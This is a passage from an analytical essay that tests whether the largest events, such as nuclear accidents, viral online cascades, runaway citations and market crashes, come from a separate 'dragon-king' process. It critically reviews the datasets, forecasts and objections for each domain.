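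This cannot explain Monju, which has no recorded radiation release. Sodium coolant leaked and caught fire at the prototype reactor, but no fuel melted. The reactor then stood idle for more than 14 years. Cost is the right measure for a society deciding how much risk to accept, but the amount of radiation released is better for finding out whether the worst accidents have a different physical cause.

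The scores in the radiation list imply that Three Mile Island released about 80% as much radiation as Chernobyl, but according to the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, an industry account, the radiation at Three Mile Island was contained and harmed neither people nor the environment. If the Three Mile Island score is wrong, there are only three outliers. If it is right, a reactor can release that much radiation with its containment intact, so containment failure does not distinguish the four outliers.

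### Objections to the data

The choice of events also affects the results. Eight of the 15 costliest accidents in the 2015 list happened at Sellafield, Rocky Flats, Kyshtym and a research reactor in Idaho, not at commercial power stations. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) defends including the whole fuel cycle because it shows the full effect of the technology and because accident-prone sites often combine several kinds of facility. But the paper divides the number of accidents by the number of operating reactors, which is a poor measure of exposure for a waste tank or a weapons plant.

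The costs are at least as uncertain. Between the two lists, the estimate for Chernobyl rose eightfold and the one for Three Mile Island fourfold. Five accidents from the 1950s, with costs between $1.5 billion and $8.2 billion in the 2015 list, are missing from the 15 costliest in the 2016 list, even though the lowest cost in that list is only $1 billion.

The group changed its method in later databases. In *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) recorded safety and cost separately for about 900 events, and measured safety by how close the core came to damage. Ayoub, Stankovski and colleagues (2021) expanded the collection to 1,250 events in *The ETH Zurich curated nuclear events database*, and found that design flaws are a leading cause of safety system failures.

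### A threshold in one chain of failures

The obvious physical candidate for a distinct process is the loss of containment after a core melts. Containment keeps most of the radioactive material inside, so the release can increase by orders of magnitude if the containment fails.

Of the five outliers, only Fukushima clearly fits this description. At Chernobyl, a steam explosion and fire destroyed a reactor that had no full containment building. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, a cooling malfunction and human error melted part of the core at Three Mile Island, but the containment held. At Kyshtym, a tank of liquid waste exploded at a plutonium plant, so no reactor core was involved. The core at Monju did not melt.

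Chernobyl is the strongest candidate for a runaway mechanism of the kind Sornette describes. At low power, a rise in the reactor's output could speed up its own chain reaction. Western designers had excluded this feedback from their designs after losing control of a small test reactor in Idaho in 1955 (listed above). This evidence comes from the reactor's behavior and does not depend on the size of the release.

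A single chain of failures is enough to explain Fukushima. A chain of barriers can produce a power law by itself. If half of all accidents get past each barrier, and each failed barrier makes the release ten times larger, then a release ten times larger is half as common. This almost exactly matches the power law fitted to the smaller releases. If the failure of the last barrier instead makes the release a thousand times larger, the worst accidents form a cluster separated from the rest by a gap in size. The sizes then appear to come from two processes, although every accident followed the same steps.

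The difference between a near miss and a major accident can be small. The earthquake and tsunami that led to three core meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi also flooded the Fukushima Daini plant, a few miles away. One of Daini's four outside power lines survived, its operators kept control, and no core was damaged. The worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl therefore had the same trigger as a near miss.

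The barriers at Fukushima Daiichi did not fail independently, which is a better candidate for a separate process behind the largest accidents than the melting of a core. If three barriers each fail one time in ten, and do so independently, all three fail in one accident out of a thousand. But a single flood can defeat several barriers at once by disabling the cooling and its backup power together. Engineers can look for such shared weaknesses before an accident.

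Using the larger database and generic plant models, *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* (Sornette and Ayoub, 2022) attributes 95% of the risk to causes outside the plant. It estimates that new designs addressing these causes could cut Fukushima-scale accidents to about one in 300 years for the worldwide fleet. It also reports that the severity of near misses follows a power law, while the largest events form a separate dragon-king regime.

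### How often the next one will come

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette found that accidents costing more than $20 million became rarer from the 1970s on, with a sharp drop around Chernobyl. Their fitted rates imply a fall in 1986 from about 0.010 to 0.004 accidents per reactor per year. The decline since then is too small to distinguish from chance.

Accident sizes changed earlier, around the time of Three Mile Island. The median cost of these accidents fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, while the tail became much heavier, with an α of about 0.55. The three researchers suggest that better safety reduced moderate accidents but not extreme ones, and that operators began reporting more small accidents. Better reporting alone would lower the median even if no plant became safer. The heavier tail depends largely on Chernobyl, Monju and Fukushima.

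The forecast combines the two results. With 388 reactors and 0.003 accidents per reactor per year, about 1.2 accidents a year cost more than $20 million. Under the power law, the share that cost as much as Fukushima is

(20 million / 166 billion)^0.55 ≈ 0.7%,

so the chance of one is about 0.8% a year. Wheatley and colleagues then added a dragon-king regime by giving accidents above $1.1 billion a heavier tail, with an α of 0.4. This raised the yearly chance to 1.3% and gave their 2015 forecast of a 50% chance within 50 years. Without the regime, the same calculation gives about 85 years.

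The journal version, by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), gives a 50% chance of an accident like Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, and of one like Three Mile Island within 10 to 20 years. Both forecasts assume that the reforms after Fukushima made no difference, because there was too little experience to measure their effect. The 2015 paper gave a 50% chance of another Chernobyl within 27 years, based on an earlier estimate of Chernobyl's cost, $32 billion. At the revised cost, an accident as expensive as Chernobyl would be rarer than one like Fukushima.

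### The rate that engineers calculate

The nuclear industry estimates risk from the bottom up, using probabilistic safety assessments. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, trace the failures that could follow, and combine their probabilities. International guidelines call for no more than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years at old plants and one per 100,000 at new ones. Large early releases of radiation should be about ten times rarer.

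Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, compared these figures with about 15,000 reactor-years of experience. They counted five damaged cores, three at Fukushima and one each at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, or about one per 3,000 reactor-years. One of the four researchers works at the Leibstadt nuclear plant in Switzerland.

Experts dispute whether to count Fukushima as one accident or three, and whether to include Chernobyl. If Fukushima counts as one and Chernobyl is included, the total is three. The table shows how likely each total would be if the calculated rates were right and accidents were independent.

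| Assumed rate of core damage | Expected in 15,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 reactor-years | 1.5 | 19% | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 reactor-years | 0.15 | 0.05% | about 1 in 2 million |

The accident record contradicts the rate for new plants, but most operating experience comes from old plants. The record is compatible with the rate for old plants if Fukushima counts as one accident. Counting it as three is misleading in a test that assumes accidents are independent, because the same tsunami struck all three reactors.

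Other accident counts give different gaps between the observed and theoretical rates. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt in 3,704 reactor-years. WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments* quotes a tally of 23 accidents, which makes the observed rate 32 times the theoretical one. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* notes that many of the historical accidents happened early on and at experimental reactors, so such totals overstate the risk at a modern commercial plant.

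Safety specialists also object, as Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette acknowledge, that many plant assessments cover only normal operation or failures that begin inside the plant, so they don't estimate the risk from a tsunami. This is a fair defense of the method, but it also means that the published figure leaves out the cause of the costliest accident in the 2015 list.

Near misses provide a larger sample than meltdowns. Nuclear engineers call them precursors, meaning events that could have damaged a core if more had gone wrong, not signs that appear only before large accidents. Wheatley and colleagues gave each near miss a probability of ending in core damage, added up the probabilities and divided by the reactor-years.

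For the United States since 1980, the estimated rate is one case of core damage per 17,000 reactor-years or so, in line with the plants' own assessments and far below the rate before Three Mile Island. Rose and Sweeting used accident lists from the *Guardian* newspaper and Sovacool, and found little or no effect of learning, depending on the list.

For Japan, South Korea and India together, ordinary near misses imply a rate of one case in about 7,000 reactor-years. Including the events of March 2011 raises the estimated rate nearly tenfold. The increase could reflect a separate process, since nothing in the ordinary record suggested so high a rate, or one rare flood that struck several reactors at once. The 2,800 reactor-years of data are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

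The method is only a partly independent check, because its probabilities come from plant models or rough conversions of official severity ratings. Between 2000 and 2010, the American regulator's models failed to capture 30% of the significant near misses. The plants' calculations and the near-miss estimates can therefore agree while both omit the same kind of accident.

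## Online hits and scientific citations

Online platforms and citation databases record millions of items, so researchers have far more data for judging the tail than the few dozen events available for wars and reactor accidents. They can often also trace how an item spread from person to person, which they cannot do from a list of death tolls.

### Large cascades without a special process

Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, followed about a billion cascades on Twitter from July 2011 to June 2012. Each cascade began when a user posted a link to a news story, video, picture or petition, and included every repost they could trace to that user. The average cascade had 1.3 posts, counting the first, so at most 30% of the links got any reposts. One cascade in 4,000 reached 100 posts, and about one in 100,000 reached 1,000. Cascades ten times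 larger were thus about 25 times rarer, which corresponds to an α of about 1.4.

A link can become popular because a celebrity posts it to millions of followers, or because it passes along a chain of people who each reach a few others. To tell these apart, Goel and colleagues measured structural virality, the average number of steps between pairs of people in a cascade of reposts. It is about 2 when everyone reposts from the same person and rises as the chains get longer.

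If runaway contagion produced the largest cascades, they should have long chains. Some did, but size and structural virality were barely correlated. The correlation was about zero for pictures and videos, 0.04 for petitions and 0.2 for news. For pictures and videos, median structural virality stayed below 3 even in cascades of 10,000 posts. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) reports a similar result for the Chinese platform Weibo, where the median rises only from 1.97 to 2.26 among cascades smaller than 3,000.

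Goel and colleagues then simulated a simple contagion among 25 million users, in which each follower of a person who posts a link has the same fixed probability of reposting it. When users had similar numbers of followers, cascade sizes clustered around the average. Making some links more appealing than others produced a heavy tail, but the large cascades were all long chains, unlike the real ones.

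The best version treated every link as equally appealing and drew follower counts from a power law with an α of 1.3. Each user triggered half a repost on average. This version matched the average structural virality and its weak connection with cascade size. It roughly matched the chance of reaching 100 posts, although the paper gives that chance as one in 1,000 in this comparison and one in 4,000 elsewhere. It did not reproduce the variety of shapes among cascades of the same size, and letting the appeal of links vary as well did not help.

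A contagion this weak can still produce giant cascades because a few users have enormous audiences. In the simulation the average user has about 42 followers, so half a repost per user means each follower has about a 1.2% chance of reposting. A user with a million followers then triggers about 12,000 reposts. The largest cascades follow the same rule as the smallest but reached someone with a huge audience. The mismatch in shapes means something is missing from the model, but the sizes alone are no reason to add a second process.

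### What a forecaster can know at the start

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict the size of Twitter cascades before they began. They used 852 million tweets from February 2015, training their models on the first three weeks and testing them on the fourth. Models that used only a tweet's content explained less than 5% of the variation in cascade size (R²). The best model explained 42%, or 48% on the tweets with complete data. A model that used only the average number of reposts of the author's earlier tweets did almost as well.

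To find out how much of the unexplained variation in cascade size was luck, Martin and colleagues simulated cascades on a network of seven million users, running each one 1,000 times from the same user with the same appeal. No forecaster could predict the differences between these runs. If every item was equally appealing, the highest R² a forecaster could reach was 0.93, at settings that reproduced the average size of real cascades. If appeal varied by 15% between items, the limit fell to 0.60, even for a forecaster who knew each item's appeal exactly. They suggest that the limit fell because more appealing items produce larger and more variable cascades.

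Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, recommend comparing the best existing forecast with such a ceiling before trying to develop a better one. A score of 0.48 leaves a lot of room for improvement if the ceiling is 0.93, but little if it is 0.60. Martin and colleagues consider the lower ceiling more realistic.

R² is also an unreliable measure for data like these. The counts by Goel and colleagues suggest an α below 2, and so an infinite variance. The score of 0.48 may therefore depend heavily on how well the model predicted the few largest cascades of one week. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that R² is sensitive to outliers.

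In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran eight parallel versions of a music market, so that they could compare several histories instead of observing only one. On their website, 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were divided into eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. The first group's choices served as a measure of each song's quality.

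In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than in the independent group, which had no information about others' choices. The outcomes were also less predictable, since a song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. In a second experiment, the site listed the songs in order of popularity, which strengthened the influence of earlier choices and increased both inequality and unpredictability. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

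The same song could therefore become a hit in one world and not in another because later participants amplified chance differences. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, the researchers inverted the displayed popularity of the songs, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time.

These experiments are the most direct evidence that hits can be far more popular than other items without being different in kind. But 48 songs are too few to show whether social influence also produces outliers relative to a power law.

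### Why doubling is easier to predict

Forecasts improve once a cascade is under way. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014), Cheng, Adamic and colleagues studied 150,572 photos posted on Facebook in June 2013 that users had reshared at least five times. From the first five reshares, they predicted whether a photo would reach ten. They were right 79.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy was 78% using only the timing of the reshares and 56% using only the content of the photo.

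The task is easier partly because the forecaster has already seen some of the outcome, which Martin and colleagues call "peeking". A cascade that is growing fast tends to keep growing, so the forecaster can succeed without explaining why people liked the photo.

The other reason is that the question is whether a cascade will double in size. Cascade sizes here follow a power law with an α of about 1.1, so about half of the cascades that reach any given size go on to double, which makes "yes" and "no" about equally common at every stage. Naming the hits at the start would instead require picking one cascade out of thousands.

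Success at predicting doubling is therefore weak evidence that giants can be predicted. With α at 1, one in 200 photos with five reshares would reach 1,000. Even a test that correctly classified 80% of those photos and 80% of the rest would produce so many false positives that only 2% of the photos it picked out would reach 1,000.

Cheng and colleagues found that predictions became more accurate as a cascade grew, so it was easier to predict whether 25 reshares would become 50 than whether five would become ten. But among photos that reached at least 1,000 reshares, it was harder to tell from the first reshares which would spread furthest than among photos that reached at least 100. This would be expected if the same process produced large and small cascades.

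### Papers that run away

Scientific citations provide the best evidence that the largest events come from a different process. In *Runaway Events Dominate the Heavy Tail of Citation Distributions*, Golosovsky and Solomon (2012) counted the citations that 418,438 physics papers from the 1980s had received by 2008. The average paper had 24. A lognormal curve fitted papers with up to 400 citations, and a power law with an α of 2.15 fitted those with up to about 1,000. All 190 papers above that level had more citations than either curve predicted, and the excess grew with the number of citations.

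They considered three explanations and tested them on the yearly citations of 40,195 papers published in 1984.

The first was that a paper's citation rate grows more than proportionally with the citations it already has. They estimated that the rate grows as the number of citations to a power between 1.2 and 1.28, so a paper with ten times as many citations as another of the same age gains 16 to 19 times as many new ones. But the rate also falls roughly as the inverse square of the paper's age, which makes this acceleration too slow to produce the runaways.

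The second explanation was chance. They rejected it because the rates of individual papers fluctuated too little from year to year.

The third was memory, meaning that a paper's citation rate depends on its recent rate as well as its total. Among 89 papers that had 30 or 31 citations by the end of 1986, the totals in 2008 ranged from 40 to 2,254. Most papers stopped attracting many citations after about 15 years, but a few continued at the same pace. Golosovsky and Solomon's simulations produced runaway papers when they included memory, and a power law with no runaways when they left it out.

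They also report a possible warning sign of runaways. They grouped papers by total citations and, within each group, measured the correlation between the citations gained in one year and the next. It was weak for moderately cited papers but above 0.9 for those with more than 1,000 citations, the level at which the runaways appear.

Counting noise could produce much of that rise. Suppose every paper has a steady citation rate, rates within a group typically differ from the group's average by half of that average, and citations arrive at random. The correlation between years would be 0.33 for papers averaging two citations a year and 0.96 for papers averaging 100, because chance matters less in large counts. The correlation also describes a group of papers, so nobody could have used it in 1986 to identify which of the 89 would reach 2,254.

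As with the simulated epidemics, whether the runaways are dragon-kings depends on whether "process" means the rule a system follows or the state it is in. Here the rule is the same for every paper. The equation that applies to a paper with 20 citations also applies to one with 2,000, with no change needed at 1,000, and the simulations with memory generate ordinary and runaway papers together.

A change in why people cite a paper would be stronger evidence for a second process. The paper with 2,254 citations introduced a method for modeling metals, and scientists may keep citing a method for as long as they use it. Reading the citing papers could show whether this happened, without relying on the citation counts.

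Online videos do not seem to follow the same pattern as citations. Miotto, Kantz and Altmann (2016), in *Stochastic dynamics and the predictability of big hits in online videos*, analyzed ten million YouTube videos and found that the average gain in views was proportional to the views a video already had. A model of proportional growth with ordinary fluctuations greatly underestimated how often an unremarkable video became a big hit. The actual fluctuations had heavy tails, so a video could gain a very large number of views at once, and a model with such jumps did much better. That model treats the jumps as chance, but some may have an identifiable cause, such as a link from a popular website.

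### Bursts from inside and outside

Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, tried to separate such causes by how interest fades, using daily views of nearly five million YouTube videos over eight months. About 90% of the videos had little activity or fluctuated at random. The other 500,000 or so had a burst of views followed by a slow decline.

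In their model, a view can come from outside, as when a website features the video, or from an earlier viewer who passed it on. People may watch some time after they are prompted, and the chance that they watch after a delay t falls as 1/t^(1+θ). If viewers trigger few further views, total views fade at that same speed. If each viewer triggers about one more, continued sharing makes views fade more slowly. They fade slowest when sharing also produced the burst. A single value, θ = 0.4, gives all three speeds.

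| Origin of the burst | Share of all views on the peak day | Views after the peak fall as | Daily views after ten days, compared with after one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside push, little sharing | 80% to 100% | 1/t^1.4 | 4% |
| Outside push, then sharing | 20% to 80% | 1/t^0.6 | 25% |
| Sharing throughout | under 20% | 1/t^0.2 | 63% |

The measured speeds clustered around these three values. This agreement is partly a result of the method, because Crane and Sornette sorted the videos by the share of views on the peak day, and a video with nearly all its views on one day must fade fast. Growth before the peak is a better test because they did not sort by it. The videos that faded slowest had grown substantially before the peak, while the others had hardly grown.

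Bursts of views for online videos have two distinguishable origins, and one of them gives a warning because views grow before the peak. Videos that spread by sharing throughout averaged 33,693 views, only about twice the 16,524 for videos with an outside push and little sharing. Growth before the peak therefore indicates what kind of burst is coming but not whether it will be very large.

The largest one-day bursts of views may even be the least likely to follow warning signs. *New Power Law Signature of Media Exposure* (2009) examines the 124 videos in a similar YouTube collection that received more than 50,000 views in a single day, and assumes that sharing contributed little to such large, sudden bursts.

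### Feeds that choose for the viewer

Most of this evidence comes from platforms where people mainly saw what their contacts shared, but on newer video platforms an algorithm chooses what people see. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) suggests that TikTok limits the number of videos from accounts a user follows, and that videos from other accounts are more popular overall.

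Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Shorter Is Different*, compared two Chinese platforms over the same two weeks in 2024. Kuaishou carries short videos, and its algorithm selects 90% of what people watch. Bilibili carries longer videos that users usually click on themselves. The data cover the first seven days of views for 248 million videos on Kuaishou and 4.7 million on Bilibili.

| Share of all views | Kuaishou | Bilibili |
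|---|---|---|
| Top 20% of videos | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Top 0.1% | 58.8% | 28.9% |
| Top 0.01% | 22.7% | 6.8% |

Views are more concentrated on Kuaishou than on Bilibili, but the figures show no sign of runaway hits at the very top of either platform. Under a power law, the top tenth of any group of leading videos gets the same share of that group's views. On Kuaishou, each tenfold narrowing between the top 20% and the top 0.1% kept about 80% of the views, but narrowing from the top 0.1% to the top 0.01% kept only 39%. On Bilibili, the figures were 59% and 24%. The biggest hits were therefore smaller than the videos below them would suggest, the opposite of the pattern in citations. However, three shares are a crude substitute for an outlier test, and the seven-day limit cuts off videos that were still growing.

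*SILC* (2026), a paper on video delivery, reports that views of 2.65 million TikTok videos closely follow a Pareto-type curve, with the most-viewed 20% receiving 80% of the views. Views are far less concentrated than on Kuaishou, but the TikTok data are harder to interpret. Users donated the data, so the sample probably misses most of the videos that almost nobody watched.

Attention could be concentrated on a few videos without being concentrated on a few creators. Chen and colleagues found that the ranking of one creator's videos varied more on Kuaishou than on Bilibili, and that creators whose typical video did poorly had a better chance of a hit there, defined as a video in the top 5%. This should make hits harder to predict at the start, since an author's track record was by far the most useful predictor on Twitter.

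Chen and colleagues suggest that an algorithm can judge who will like a video more easily once many people have watched it, which gives popular videos a further advantage. Here too, the growth rate rises with size, but a company sets the rule. If the rule is the same for every video, the hits come from one process. If the company shows a video more widely once it passes a set number of views, or its staff promote it by hand, a second process begins at that point. The company's records could show which of these happens, but view counts cannot.

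## Whether large events give warning: market bubbles and a laboratory test

Videos that spread by sharing gain views before their peak, but their early growth does not predict how high the peak will be. Sornette makes a stronger claim about financial markets. He argues that many great crashes end bubbles, and that a growing bubble leaves a recognizable pattern in prices that can be used to estimate when it will end. Since 2007 his group has issued dated forecasts, which outsiders can check against what happened.

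### The log-periodic power law

An investment that gains the same percentage every year grows exponentially. In Sornette's account of a bubble, the percentage itself keeps rising, because buyers imitate each other and every rise attracts more of them. Growth of this kind cannot continue past a definite moment, the critical time. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2009), in *Bubble Diagnosis and Prediction*, a study of two Chinese stock-market bubbles, write the log-periodic power law model as

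ln p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m + C(t_c − t)^m cos(ω ln(t_c − t) + φ).

- p(t) is the price at time t, and t_c is the critical time, so t_c − t is the time left.
- A is the logarithm of the price at the critical time.
- B is negative and sets how far the price starts below that final level.
- m lies between 0 and 1, which makes the curve steepen all the way to t_c.
- C is the size of the oscillations around the curve.
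- ω sets how quickly the oscillations shorten, and φ shifts them in time.

With m at 1/3, the price grows more than 20 times as fast ten days before the critical time as it did 1,000 days before. Each oscillation is shorter than the one before it by a factor of e^(2π/ω), which is 2.7 when ω is 6.36, the middle of the range that researchers have reported for past crashes. A peak 1,000 days before the critical time would then be followed by peaks 372, 139, 52 and 19 days before it.

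*Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (Brée and Joseph, 2010) sets out step by step how Johansen, Sornette and Ledoit derived the formula from a model of traders. Each trader is either optimistic or pessimistic and tends to copy the majority of his neighbors. As imitation strengthens, everyone becomes more likely to sell at once. Investors who know this stay in the market only if the price rises fast enough to compensate them for the risk. If a crash would cost them 20% and has a 0.5% chance of happening on a given day, the price must rise by 0.1% a day. If the chance goes up to 5%, the price must rise by 1% a day. The price therefore accelerates as a crash becomes more likely.

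The oscillations come from an assumption about how traders are connected. The modelers start with two linked traders and replace the link with a diamond of four links and two new traders. They then do the same to every new link, over and over. The resulting network looks the same only at certain magnifications, which makes the risk of a crash oscillate.

The critical time marks the end of the bubble. A crash is most likely then, but it may come earlier or not at all. Bastiaensen, Cauwels and colleagues (2009) note in *The Chinese Equity Bubble* that the model does not predict what happens after the critical point. This makes the forecasts hard to refute, since only continued rapid growth would clearly contradict one.

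### Four forecasts from 2007 to 2009

Sornette's 2009 paper on dragon-kings presents four forecasts. He calls three of them successful, and the last was still open when he wrote.

In early September 2007, Sornette and Zhou concluded that Chinese shares were in a bubble that would end in early 2008. Sornette announced this in October at a hedge-fund conference in Stockholm, where participants told him that the Chinese government would not allow turmoil before the Beijing Olympics. The index of Chinese companies traded in Hong Kong peaked on 2 November 2007 and fell 25% in three weeks. It was 45% below its peak by 19 March 2008 and 77% below a year after the peak. Sornette correctly identified the bubble despite the disagreement of a well-informed audience, but it ended at least two months earlier than he had predicted. Jiang and colleagues also claim an advance prediction for the Shanghai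 index, but that index had peaked on 16 October, just before the conference.

The oil forecast dates from June 2008, and the price peaked on 3 July. Sornette shows the fitted curves in a chart but states no range of dates.

On 19 February 2009 the group analyzed credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults and so rise in price as fear grows. The fits pointed to a crash in swap prices between March and May. Sornette counts this as a success, but the paper includes no prices from after the forecast.

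The open case was the Shanghai index, for which Bastiaensen and colleagues posted a forecast on 10 July 2009. They made ten fits to data ending on 9 July, each with a different start date. The middle 60% of the predicted critical times fell between 17 and 27 July, and all ten fell between 10 July and 10 August. On 29 July the index had its steepest fall since the previous November. It recovered to a peak on 4 August and then lost 22% during the month, the worst result among 89 indices that Bloomberg tracked.

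The peak came eight days after the narrow window closed but inside the wide one. In the original forecast, the wide window is the range of all ten fits. Jiang and colleagues describe it as the 10% to 90% range, with an 80% probability of containing the turn, and *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* (2010) says that the peak fell within the "5-95% confidence limits". These percentages measure how closely ten overlapping fits agree, not how often windows like this have been right.

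### Sealed forecasts

Xu and colleagues argue that a correct prediction supports a theory more strongly than an explanation after the event, because someone can always find a theory that fits the past. But a correct prediction is weak evidence if the forecaster can leave out failed predictions. The group began the Financial Bubble Experiment at ETH Zurich in November 2009 to prevent such omissions.

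In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) scan thousands of price series and write their forecasts in a document that they keep secret. At first they publish only the document's digital fingerprint, a string of characters computed from the file that would change if anyone altered the file. About six months later they release the document, and anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. They promised to reveal every forecast, successful or not.

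The experiment's two hypotheses were that researchers can identify bubbles before they end and that they can forecast the end with a reliability better than chance. But the group did not define a successful forecast in advance and left "better than chance" to be quantified later. The table shows the four forecasts from November and December 2009, with the group's own judgments from May 2010.

| Asset | Window for the end (middle 60% of dates) | What happened by late April 2010 | The group's judgment |
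|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian shares | 27 October to 29 November 2009 | Growth stopped; an 11% fall came about two weeks after even the wider window had closed | Success |
| Gold, in dollars | 5 November 2009 to 25 February 2010 | A 13% fall over 68 days, starting inside the window | Success |
| European corporate bonds | 27 October 2009 to 16 January 2010 | Yearly growth had slowed from 20% to 9.1% one or two months before the forecast; the largest later fall was 0.7% | Bubble ended before the forecast |
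| Cotton | 31 December 2009 to 16 March 2010 | A 12% fall inside the window, then a steep rise | Partial success or failure |

With the four earlier forecasts, this makes eight. Oil and gold are reasonable hits, and the corporate bonds are a miss. Whether the other five count as hits depends on how they are scored. The Chinese bubble of 2007 was real but ended before the forecast date, and in 2009 the Shanghai market turned just outside the narrow window. No outcome data are given for the credit default swaps. Brazilian shares stopped rising on time but fell late. Cotton prices fell when forecast but later started rising again.

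The sealed forecasts also concern fairly small events. The group explains that bubbles like those that ended in 1987, 2000 and 2008 come once or twice a decade at most, too rarely to test within an academic career, so it looked for moderate bubbles instead. Falls of 11% to 13% are common, and the group itself reports that cotton had suffered comparable ones in the previous year. Even if every forecast had been correct, the test would have shown only that some changes of trend are predictable, which does not establish that dragon-kings are predictable.

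The second volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2010) named seven bubbles in May 2010 and gave time windows for four of them, but did not list the outcomes. One of the seven was gold priced in Swiss francs. Nine days earlier, the group had reported that gold priced in dollars had left its bubble. Cotton, also among the seven, had been listed once before and appeared a third time that November.

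The largest set of forecasts is from November 2010. Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010), in the third volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, named 27 bubbles and gave time windows for 25. They later scored each forecast 1 (best), 0 or −1 (worst), and called the scores "somewhat subjective". Excluding copper and sugar, 15 of the remaining 23 windows scored 1, five scored 0 and three scored −1. Cotton, which had a two-day window, was among the 15.

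The 23 forecasts, 15 of which succeeded, were not independent. At least 20 of the 25 assets, including at least 13 of the 15 with the best score, had a major correction within three days of 10 November 2010, the last day of data in the analysis. The successes therefore amount to little more than one correct call on a general fall in prices. For 23 of the 25 assets, the wider window (the middle 90% of dates) had also opened by 10 November, so a fall already under way could count in the forecast's favor.

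To show skill, the group would need to compare the 25 assets with others it had not named. If most of those also fell that week, the scan had found nothing special about the 25.

### Objections to the early evidence

The demand to count failed predictions goes back to 1999, when Laloux, Potters and colleagues, researchers linked to a French investment firm, published a short critique, *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?* They disclosed that Sornette had privately told one of them in May 1995 to expect a crash in Japanese government bonds by the end of that month. The firm bought $1 million of put options, which gain value when prices fall. The crash did not happen, and the firm avoided a loss only by careful trading.

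Physicists had meanwhile publicized a successful forecast of the stock-market fall of October 1997, including a bet on it that paid about five to one, without mentioning the failed forecast. Laloux and colleagues objected that one success in at least two attempts proves nothing. They added that odds of five to one imply a market probability of about 20% for such a fall.

They also checked the oscillations without fitting the full formula. The S&P 500 had five major lows between 1994 and October 1997, and the gaps between them were 403, 182, 97 and 44 days. The second gap is 0.45 times the first, and the third is 0.53 times the second. Continuing the pattern gives a fourth gap of about 48 days, close to the actual 44. But the same rule gives another low about 20 days later, at the end of November, and perhaps one more nine days after that, and neither occurred. Hong Kong's index had at least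 two additional lows that broke the sequence.

The test is a little strict, because the model allows the pattern to stop after the critical time, which the October fall could have marked. Laloux and colleagues reply that without the sixth low, the idea of a critical point is meaningless.

In *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* (2001), the economist Feigenbaum pointed out that a flexible curve can closely fit a price series by accident, because each day's price starts from the previous day's and the series wanders. He therefore looked for the log-periodic pattern in the daily changes of the S&P 500 from 1980 to 1987. The pattern was statistically significant over the whole period, but not when he left out the last year before the crash. Without that year, the best fit put the crash in June 1986, 16 months too early.

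The pattern should be strongest at the end, when growth accelerates most, so removing the last year also removes much of the evidence. This is a fair defense of the theory, but it does not help a forecaster, who in 1986 had only the earlier data and would have predicted the wrong date. Sornette and Johansen disputed the analysis in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*. In *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, Feigenbaum stood by his result and noted that the years up to 1986 cover most of the supposed pattern.

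He also found that the formula fits the S&P 500 before the downturns of 1974, 1997 and 1998, and fits equally well before a fall of less than 1% in 1985. If the pattern also precedes trivial falls, it is not the kind of precursor the dragon-king hypothesis requires.

### Unstable fits

Brée and Joseph tested the model on Hong Kong's Hang Seng index from 1970 to 2008. They counted a crash whenever the index fell at least 25% from a one-year high within 60 weekdays, which gave 11 crashes. For seven of them, the best-fitting curve had values of m and ω inside the ranges that Johansen and Sornette had published.

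Eight of the 11 crashes were among the data used to set those ranges, so the other three are the better test. The fit for 2007 was excellent and put the critical time on the day the fall began. The fits for 1981 and 2000 were well outside the ranges.

They also tested the explanation behind the formula. If investors demand a rising price as payment for the risk of a crash, the expected price can never fall during a bubble. Yet in 18 of 30 fits that Johansen and Sornette had published, the curve falls part of the time. Brée and Joseph conclude that the proposed mechanism must be wrong, at least for those fits.

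Their most practical finding is that very different curves, with different forecast dates, can fit the same prices almost equally well, as the table shows for two of the crashes. The error is the typical distance between the curve and the index, in index points.

| Peak | Fit | Error | Days until the critical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Best | 35.0 | 52 |
| | Second | 35.6 | 26 |
| | Third | 37.0 | 3 |
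| March 2000 | Best | 711 | 290 |
| | Second | 720 | 264 |
| | Third | 744 | 9 |

For the peak of March 2000, accepting a fit with less than 5% more error moves the forecast from January 2001 to early April 2000. Brée and Joseph cite *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, by Brée, Challet and Peirano, which traces this instability to the shape of the fitting problem. Tiny changes in ω can raise the error sharply, so a computer search easily misses the best value. Large changes in m and ω together can leave the error almost unchanged, so the data hardly determine them.

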